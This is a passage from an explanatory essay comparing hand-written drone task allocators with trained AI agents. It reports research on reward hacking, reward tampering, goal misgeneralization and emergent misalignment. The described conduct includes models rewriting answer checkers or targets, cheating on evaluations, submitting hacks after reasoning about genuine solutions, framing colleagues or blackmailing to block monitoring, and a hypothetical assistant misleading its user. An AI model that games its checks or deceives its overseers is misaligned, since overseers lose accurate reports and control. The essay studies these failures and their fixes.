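| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Out of ten long tasks, a model solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first two methods and longer under the third.

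Each of the three rules can distort the result. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong when a shortcut was available. Counting it as success measures the ability to pass the tests by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting numbers robust, and it relied partly on other test results supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review.

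In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cheating is one difficulty, and another is that the June estimate of over 270 hours was far longer than the tasks in the suite.

### Recent rates

More recent comparisons show large differences between models. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tracks shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models had rates of 75%, and Grok had 78%.

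Gray Swan, an AI security company, released its own figures on 1 December, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. It counted cases in which a model exploited gaps in the scoring instead of completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Grok 4.7 was 50.9%. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

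Claude Opus 5.5 is at 11% in one comparison and 4.1% in the other. It is well below Grok and Gemini models in both, so the broad ranking may be more reliable than the percentages.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate also complicates the pattern from earlier work. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. By December 2026, a new model from a leading developer had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Its developer may have reduced the behaviour, or the model may cheat in ways the test doesn't detect. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully before concluding that the problem was gone.

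## Where the analogy with trained models breaks down

An allocator that leaves a village unserved can't raise its score by editing the village's point value, and leaving the village out doesn't change how it plans other missions. Some trained agents can edit their own scoring, and some that learn to game one task start to misbehave in unrelated ones. These differences come partly from training and partly from how much engineers let each system change.

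### What the system can change

An allocator chooses only the plan, $x$. The point values, the constraints and the formula are fixed inputs. If $p$ stands for those inputs, the allocator solves

$$\max_{x}\; J(x; p)$$

An agent that works on a computer may be able to edit the files that contain $p$, which turns the problem into

$$\max_{x,\,p}\; J(x; p)$$

In the starvation example, the best endless plan earns 180 points from tasks worth 20 each. A system that could change the value of each task from 20 to 2,000 would score 18,000 for the same flights. Changing the process that produces the score is called reward tampering.

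In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where tampering is possible and easy to detect. A language model must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 20, for instance, it could answer $(7+3) \times 2$. The puzzle is in one file and the program that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. Instead of solving the puzzle, it could change the target to 12, the sum of the three numbers, or rewrite the checking program so that every answer passes.

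The model earns its reward when the check passes. Khalifa and colleagues also test each answer against the original puzzle, but training never uses that result. A run counts as reward hacking if it passes the check without solving the original puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained only with reinforcement learning, hacked about 61% of the puzzles in the final test, always by changing the target. A 7-billion-parameter model, which had seen some examples of hacking before reinforcement learning, hacked 96%, almost always by rewriting the checking program.

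Much of this difference depends on what the system can change. The trained traffic networks that stopped their cars on the ramp controlled only acceleration, so they could exploit their reward but not edit it. Conversely, GenProg, an evolutionary program with no neural network, produced a program that deleted the files used to score it. An exact solver would also rewrite the checking program if an engineer included that program's text among the solver's variables.

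A classical allocator can influence some inputs to its score, as the drone did when it waited to collect a growing bonus. An engineer can find all of these inputs by checking which terms in the objective depend on the plan. But nobody can write a complete list of the ways an agent with a command line and a network connection could influence its score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted outside their task, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although the agents realized that this was out of scope.

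The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is more than a collection of local bugs once models can reason about how developers evaluate them. That seems right for agents with broad access, but the puzzle-solving models needed only two editable files to hack their reward.

### How reward shapes an agent

An exact allocator evaluates its formula every time it plans. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to adjust a network during training, and afterwards the network usually acts without calculating the reward.

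Suppose an agent either makes an honest attempt at a task or uses a hack, and it chooses the hack with probability $p$. A basic training method called policy gradient changes the log-odds of the hack by an average of

$$\eta\, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{hack}} - R_{\text{honest}})$$

per attempt. Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments, and the two $R$ terms are the average rewards. Say the hack always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. If the agent uses the hack half the time, the average change is $0.125\eta$. If it uses the hack one time in a hundred, the change is about $0.005\eta$, or 25 times smaller. If it never tries the hack, training does nothing to encourage it. An exact solver would choose the hack in all three cases.

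The puzzle experiments fit this account. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight ordinary language models reinforcement learning with the same exploitable reward. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of those solutions, about 1.2%, contained hacks. Two of the models that had not hacked before now hacked more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation.

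Those examples got into the data because Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the check, a common quality filter that hacked solutions also pass. In a further experiment, they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks. One 3-billion-parameter model levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when hacks made up 5% of the examples, and at roughly 50% when they made up 10% or 20%.

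The hacking rate of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, stayed near zero even after the model had seen examples of the hacks, and Khalifa and colleagues can only suggest that its earlier training differed. Still, under the same reward, some models solved the puzzles as intended and others kept hacking, depending on what they had learned before. An exact allocator given the same formula, constraints and data always returns a plan with the same score, whatever missions it planned earlier.

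It is risky to assume that a trained agent is trying to get reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three rival predictions about powerful AI systems. They might pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a mixture of habits that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these systems could earn high reward in training, so a developer can't tell from high reward alone which kind they have produced.

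Some evidence suggests that reward becomes more prominent in the reasoning of current models. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models, over parts of their reinforcement learning, reasoned more about how someone might be rewarding, grading or overseeing them. They did this in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. An agent that wanted reward would reason this way, but so would one with another aim that found the grader's rules helped it succeed.

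### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The failures described so far involve a flaw in something a person wrote. Trained agents can also fail when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent as competently pursuing an unintended goal, which matches the intended goal in every training situation but differs from it later.

In one of their experiments, Shah and colleagues used an agent that moves around a grid, earning a point for each apple it collects and losing a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn nothing by themselves, but each can destroy one monster. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around and collecting shields makes sense. When they then let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields at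 the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps switched to apples.

An exact planner with the same rules and rewards would also switch to apples, because a shield can't improve the score once the monsters are gone. It calculates the consequences of each plan from the formula, so it doesn't need experience of a grid without monsters.

In another case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than random movement. It kept following even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. The reward was correct, but the agent still behaved as though its goal was to follow the bot.

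Shah and colleagues, following Ortega and colleagues, use three kinds of objective to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, the design objective is what the designer writes down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

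The fixed-risk fleet stays at base because its model of risk is wrong. Its written objective also rewards reaching targets, and if an engineer corrects the risk model, the same formula sends the drones out. The allocator never acquired a preference for safety, so the fleet is not a counterexample, even though it behaves as if safety were its only goal. The agent that collects shields has no separate risk model to correct, and longer training episodes fixed its behavior.

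Studying allocators therefore reveals little about goal misgeneralization, at least when a person wrote the whole objective. It is also unclear how common goal misgeneralization is among trained agents. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they say that such examples provide little information about how likely it is.

### Does gaming one task lead to misbehaviour in others?

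If an allocator uses the same threat table for every mission, one wrong entry can ground drones in several places. An engineer can predict which missions will be affected by finding everywhere the allocator uses that entry. Missions that don't use it will be unaffected.

Language models can fail in less predictable ways. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The AI company Anthropic reported that this happened to models that learned to hack the rewards in its own training environments. Outside researchers don't have access to those models or environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with publicly available models.

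Researchers trained models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on programming contests whose scoring had three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes. In another, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The researchers then gave the models six tests of misalignment. In the "frame colleague" test, a model acts as a trading assistant and is told that its company will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager breaks the rules. The test measures how often the model fabricates a violation.

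These are the results for the models that learned to hack after training on the documents, with two runs per model:

| Model and run | Average misalignment across six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Allocators have no equivalent of a model that fabricates evidence against a colleague after training on programming contests. The overall averages are much lower than the last column, though, because misbehaviour was far rarer on average across the other five tests. The larger model was significantly more misaligned than a comparison model given the same training with the loopholes closed. The increase was less clear for the smaller model because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. The documents alone also made two of the four models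 more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't be the whole cause.

Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in this version. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all the models learned to hack, but the larger GPT-OSS model showed less misalignment than before. They conclude that their training consistently produced hacking but produced emergent misalignment inconsistently.

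Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with another public model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to hack. Their tests for misalignment included whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system.

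They then repeated the training with a sentence added to the prompt: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. The problems, loopholes and reward were the same, so whether hacking leads to broader misalignment seems to depend partly on how the prompt describes hacking. Adding the same sentence as a comment in an allocator's code wouldn't change its plan.

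Inoculation prompting doesn't work in every case. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it in their models. Hacking also carries over to similar tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that had learned to hack number puzzles also hacked unfamiliar programming problems.

### Instructions that the system has read

An allocator guarantees every village a visit only if someone writes that requirement as a constraint, whereas a language model can be given the requirement in an ordinary sentence, which may or may not affect what the model does.

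In one version of Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. But training still rewarded hacks, and all four models learned to hack under most of the training settings.

Disobeying an instruction is weak evidence that a model knows it is doing something unwanted. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$, where the model has to ask the user for the two unknown values. The prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known. When the expression was $6 + 2$, Gopher responded, "What's 6?" It probably copied the pattern of asking a question first, and nothing suggests that it understood the instruction and chose to ignore it.

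A model's written reasoning can be better evidence. In the runs that combined documents with the prompt, Golechha and colleagues found that three of the four models mentioned hacking in their reasoning more often when they hacked more often. A model that writes about using a forbidden loophole and then uses it must have represented the loophole in some form. The fourth model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, hacked without mentioning it, so its reasoning doesn't show whether it recognized the hack.

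GPT-5 often cheated on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tests under a looser prompt, but it cheated on almost none of them when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a small adjustment, such as a different prompt, is enough to make it do the task well. By that definition, GPT-5 was capable of reporting the faulty tests, so its cheating wasn't a failure of ability.

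A system that represents its user's wishes could also work against attempts to correct it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user named Alice. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant argues for a restaurant instead, reminding her how much she misses the curry and falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A simple scheduling program with a rule in favour of restaurants might also book the wrong place, but it wouldn't try to change Alice's mind.

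An allocator could come closer to manipulating the commander if an engineer added the commander's reactions to its planning model. Suppose the objective rewarded each plan the commander approved, and the model predicted that commanders approve plans that list every village. The solver would then favour plans that put the neglected village last each time, so that replanning always postponed it. That would be a kind of manipulation, but the engineer would have written both the incentive and the prediction.

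### Reading a formula and testing a network

Anyone who suspects that an allocator is neglecting a village can recalculate the two scores, 171 for serving it first and 180 for never serving it, and see that no term penalizes a long wait. Finding a fault can take time even in readable code. Murphy spent weeks improving the game-playing program's search before finding the fault in its weights, but correcting the faulty line fixed the problem.

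A neural network has no such line. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. Researchers mostly have to infer its goal from experiments, though a good experiment can be very informative. For example, an agent in the game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. When they also made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward. The agent evidently hadn't been heading for the coin and had only collected it by accident on the way.

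The researchers could run that experiment because they already suspected that the agent was aiming for the end of the level. Asking a language model about its views doesn't require a specific suspicion, but the answers can mislead. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief in multiple-choice answers, open conversation and debates, and it judged its own hacks more favourably.

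After learning to hack, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those trained without them, whereas the belief should have prevented the spread of misalignment if it had worked like the inoculation prompt. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.8%. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment, though their experiment doesn't establish the mechanism.

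Reading a model's reasoning can also miss a hack. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked on a genuine solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a hack. This happened more often when training penalised departures from the original model's behaviour more strongly. Good results on ordinary tests may also mislead, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

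*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs, then looking for differences in behaviour to measure whether it seeks reward. Jose and Stastny's result suggests one reason for care, because their model expressed the belief they had tried to instil but generalized as if it held a different one.

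### Planners that contain learned parts

The contrast is sharpest between an allocator written entirely by a person and an agent whose behavior is entirely learned. Some planners combine handwritten and learned parts. AlphaGo combined a search over moves with trained networks that evaluated positions. Stahlberg and Byrne's translation program also combined the two, and its exact search often proved that an empty translation was optimal under the scores of a trained model that nobody could interpret.

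**Learned weights.** Shah and colleagues give an example without a neural network, in which an assistant learns to book flights by observing Alice's choices. It gives each flight the score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \times \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \times \text{night}$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and then it books the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are $-1$, $-5$ and $-3$, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her past choices and finds $1$, $-5$ and $2$. The first three flights below come from one of those choices, and the last two are an invented later offer.

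| Flight | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later offer: cost 3, nonstop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Later offer: cost 9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

The first flight is the best of the original three under both sets of weights. For the later offer, the assistant books the expensive night flight, although Alice would much prefer the cheap one. Her past choices were correct data, but they didn't contain enough information to determine her preferences.

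This is goal misgeneralization in a program that works just like an allocator with a weighted objective. The same could happen to a fleet whose operator estimates target values from a commander's past decisions. If every urgent request so far came from the hospital district, the program might learn to base values on the district instead of the urgency. An exact solver would then find the best allocation for the wrong values. With three weights, an engineer could at least notice that the program rewards high prices, but a network that estimated the same values would offer no such clue.

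**Objectives written by a language model.** A fleet operator could ask a language model to turn a request in plain English into a formula and constraints, and then have an ordinary solver find the best plan. An engineer could still read the formula, so a forgotten constraint would be no harder to find than one forgotten by a person. The greater risk comes from how developers train the language model. If they reward it for the score of the solver's plan, it can earn more by leaving constraints out. Removing a constraint enlarges the set of admissible plans from $X$ to $X'$, and the best score can never fall:

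$$\max_{x \in X'} J(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in X} J(x)$$

In the factory example, the best plan scores 14 with the rule that each machine needs a motor and 15 without it. A language model rewarded for the score would have an incentive to omit the rule, just as the puzzle-solving model had an incentive to change its target. The solver's proof of optimality would be valid with or without the rule.

A classical allocator that replans after every step remains classical, because it applies the same formula to new data each time. The comparison with trained models changes if the allocator also updates its estimates using the results of its own missions.

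Suppose a fleet can visit one of two villages each day and keeps an average of the points it earns at each. Village A always yields 10 points. Village B yields 12 on average, but the first visit was in bad weather and earned only 8. The allocator picks the village with the higher average, so it goes to A every day and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for B. After 100 days, it has earned about 200 points less than it would have by visiting B. The objective is correct and the solver is exact, but B goes unvisited because of one unlucky reading and the allocator's later choices.

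Shah and colleagues observed a more dramatic feedback loop in an agent that kept learning as it chopped down trees for reward. On a grid with room for ten trees, the chance that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 when nine are standing, 0.09 when one is, and one in a million when none are. The agent was clumsy at first, so trees were plentiful and chopping faster always brought more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

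An exact planner that knew the regrowth rule and planned far enough ahead would have preserved the trees from the start. The learning agent did not learn that trees could run out until it had cut them all down. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and none grew back.

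## Which repairs work on both kinds of system

If a starved delivery and a hacked test have the same cause, a repair aimed at that cause should help with both. Success with both doesn't prove a shared cause, since one repair can relieve two unrelated faults. But when a repair works on an allocator and fails on a trained agent, the reason usually shows how the two systems differ. The most direct repair for an allocator is to let the operator change the weights in the objective during the mission.

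### Changing the weights in mid-mission

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tried this with 30 people, only one of whom had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones once the operator approved the launch. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The first of the changing orders was to search without destroying anything, and the last was to destroy every hostile target.

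The adjustable objective had five goals: covering area, completing search tasks the operator requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten participants worked with a fixed objective, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. Selected goals got a weight of 1 and unselected goals got 0.05, except for destroying targets, which got 0 when unselected so that the allocator would not plan attacks without permission.

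Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who could combine goals corrected the labels of unidentified targets more accurately than people with the fixed objective, and they reacted faster to some messages. They also rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did. The groups were busy for about the same share of the time and were about equally satisfied with the allocator's plans.

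The people limited to one goal found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders put searching first. But they changed the objective an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine goals. Three of them destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface made no difference, the chance of all three being in this group would be about 3%. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant adjusting led to mistakes, though poor training or design could also explain them. Every launch needed the operator's approval, so the weights alone could not have caused these violations. But leaving the destruction goal unselected should have prevented the violations, because the allocator sent the armed vehicle to attack only when the operator had selected it.

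In an earlier study that Clare and colleagues describe, six people planned drone missions with instructions to maximize target value and minimize mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from the interface without adjustable weights. The participants still preferred the interface that gave them the most control, and they said afterwards that they had also considered risk. Whether their adjustments made the plans worse depends on whether risk should have counted.

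Neither study shows that adjustable weights produce better missions. Clare and colleagues didn't measure trust directly, but participants' comments suggest that control over the weights doesn't guarantee trust. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

Changing a weight in a trained agent's reward has no effect until someone retrains the agent. During a mission, the operator can change only the agent's instructions.

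### Changing the tasks

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) used an earlier version of the same system. Operators could not change the weights in this version, but they could add search tasks and ask the allocator to include a particular task in its plan. The system prompted them to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

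The analysis covers only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans as instructed. They changed about 30% of the plans. Cummings and colleagues compared these participants with a single operator who accepted every plan in 27 runs and never added a search task unprompted.

With the nine active operators, the fleet found up to 50% more targets and, at the two shorter intervals, searched up to 30% more area. It did not track or destroy targets any better. The operators were busy 44% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance can drop sharply. Cummings and colleagues did not measure trust. The nine had also performed significantly better than the other 22, so the gain in targets found would probably be smaller with typical operators.

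The gain probably came from operators making up for the vehicles' short planning horizon. Each vehicle planned its search path only four waypoints ahead, but an operator could see a remote, unsearched area on the map and send a vehicle there. This would explain why operators helped with finding targets but not with tracking them. Changing weights would not have lengthened the planning horizon, just as it cannot make the fixed-risk planner account for the protection one drone's strike gives another.

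### Rules that no plan may break

Unlike a weight, a hard constraint guarantees that any plan the solver returns will satisfy it, at least according to the planning model. In the system that Cummings and colleagues tested, every vehicle had to return for fuel in time, however many points it could earn by staying out. If an operator requested a task that didn't fit, the display showed that it had been rejected.

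A constraint can also become impossible to meet. Suppose a vehicle serves one task per step, eleven tasks arrive every ten steps, and no task may wait more than five steps. The backlog grows by one task every ten steps, so after about 50 steps no plan can meet the limit. The solver then returns no plan, which is worse than a late delivery. If the engineer applies the limit only to certain villages, the vehicle spends less time on the others, and one of those may become neglected instead.

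*An Optimal Task Allocation Strategy for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) softens the constraints instead. Each robot has a slack variable for each task, which sets how far the robot can relax that task's constraints, and priorities are expressed as limits on these variables. This keeps the problem solvable but no longer guarantees that the original constraints are met.

A rule for a trained agent is more reliable when the environment enforces it than when the agent is left to follow it. Golechha and colleagues' models learned to use loopholes that their prompt had forbidden. But if the files that contain the target and the checking program are read-only, a puzzle-solving model cannot edit them, whatever it has learned. Read-only files work for the same reason as a constraint on an allocator, because both remove the unwanted option.

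The engineer still has to think of which options to remove. For example, a coding agent that cannot edit its tests may be able to write code that recognizes the tests. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that constraining a trained agent merely replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with that of specifying the constraints.

### Strict priority

Ranking the objectives avoids the choice of weights. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the usual method. The solver optimizes the most important objective alone, adds a constraint that preserves the result, and then optimizes the next objective. With two costs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, it solves

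$$f_1^* = \min_x f_1(x), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \min_x f_2(x) \ \text{ subject to } \ f_1(x) \le f_1^*$$

When objectives are ranked, no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) applies this to several agents that share a map, and gives the example of putting safety before energy use. Ranking also can't make a solvable problem infeasible, because the plan found at each stage is still available at the next. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (2019) makes a similar argument for ranking a robot's objectives instead of imposing limits that the robot may struggle to meet.

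Strict priority eliminates the needless detour. If the solver minimises the last vehicle's finishing time first and total flight time second, it breaks the tie in favour of the direct route, and nobody has to choose $\alpha$.

Ranking points and waiting time in strict order doesn't prevent starvation if points come first. Never serving the low task scores 180, and every plan that serves it scores less, so the solver never compares waiting times. If waiting time comes first, the vehicle serves the low task at once, but a trivial request that has waited slightly longer always goes ahead of an urgent one. *Stable Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Systems with Lexicographic Preferences* (2025) ranks whole sets of tasks in this way. One top-ranked task can outweigh any number of tasks ranked just below it, and those may never get done.

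A tolerance can help. If the solver may give up 5% of the points to shorten the longest wait, it needs only 171 of the 180, which is exactly enough to serve the low task at the first step. But the engineer must apply the 5% to the whole mission. Otherwise the allocator can give up another 5% every time it replans.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies strict priority to trained agents. Its algorithms aim for a policy that maximizes one reward and, among all policies that do so, earns the most of a second. As with an allocator, the result depends on the order of the objectives. When no honest solution can pass a set of tests, the best policy is to alter the tests if passing ranks above leaving them alone, and to leave them alone and fail if the order is reversed. An exact solver would make the same choices, so this repair carries over well in principle, but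 training may not find the best policy and doesn't prove that a policy is best when it does.

### Correcting the reward and retraining

The same correction can work for an allocator and a trained agent if their failures share a cause. An ageing penalty that rises with each step of waiting fixes starvation in an allocator, and a similar penalty in the traffic reward should give a network a reason to let the car on the ramp merge. Correcting the allocator's formula changes its next plan and leaves nothing of the old formula behind, but the network has to train again before the penalty has any effect.

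The effects of earlier training can also persist after retraining. *Conditional misalignment* describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers first trained to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, which resembled the earlier training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is low but ten times the rate without the cue.

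The effect was much larger in models trained on a mix of the two kinds of data. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions, but 22% of the time with the coding cue. More generally, penalizing the visible signs of hacking can remove them without stopping the hacking.

Retraining from a version saved before the hacking began would avoid this problem, as long as the new reward is sound. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the supposedly true reward because they found that a language model could hack it too.

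### Staying close to a trusted policy

Even if nobody can write a correct reward, a developer can limit how far training moves the agent from behaviour people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a hacked policy often does things the trusted policy almost never does. Human drivers, for instance, hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy there. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking therefore covers the traffic task, even though Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation for it.

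Their method maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The trusted policy visits each combination of situation and action with frequency $\mu_0$, and the new policy $\pi$ visits it with frequency $\mu_\pi$. The term $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_0 - 1$ under the new policy, so it is large when the new policy often does something the trusted policy rarely did. Under the trusted policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward.

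Suppose $r = 0.8$ and there is only one situation, in which the new policy always takes an action that the trusted policy takes 10% of the time. Then $\chi^2$ is 9 and the penalty is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ standard deviations. If the trusted policy takes the action 0.1% of the time, the penalty is about 19 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the true reward also improves. Keeping the trusted policy incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus the penalty can't be worse than the trusted one, though it may be no better.

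Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but it compares only the probabilities of actions, using the KL divergence. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close by that measure while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Comparing situations as well as actions catches this. (In this version of the simulator, the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin and the true reward measures health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.)

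The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so $-1$ beats $-2$.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
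| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing situations and actions together. In every environment, the $\chi^2$ penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy alone. It achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in epidemic policy. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength without it.

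An allocator can use the same idea. In the earlier example with 12 flight hours, the exact solver replaced the usual four deliveries and four surveys with 12 surveys. If the objective deducts 1.5 points for each usual delivery that a plan drops, the solver keeps the usual plan. It still doesn't find the best plan, six deliveries, which is worth 18 to the commander, compared with 16 for the usual one. Because the penalty discourages change, a fleet that has always neglected one village would go on neglecting it. The filter that reduces churning also penalizes change, but it compares each plan with the one before it, so the fleet can still drift far from any plan people trust.

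The formula needs some adapting, because $\chi^2$ is infinite for anything the trusted policy never does. A new plan would be infinitely far from every old one, so the engineer has to compare something coarser, such as the number of deliveries dropped.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting, the technique that Jose and Stastny used, and published it in October 2025.

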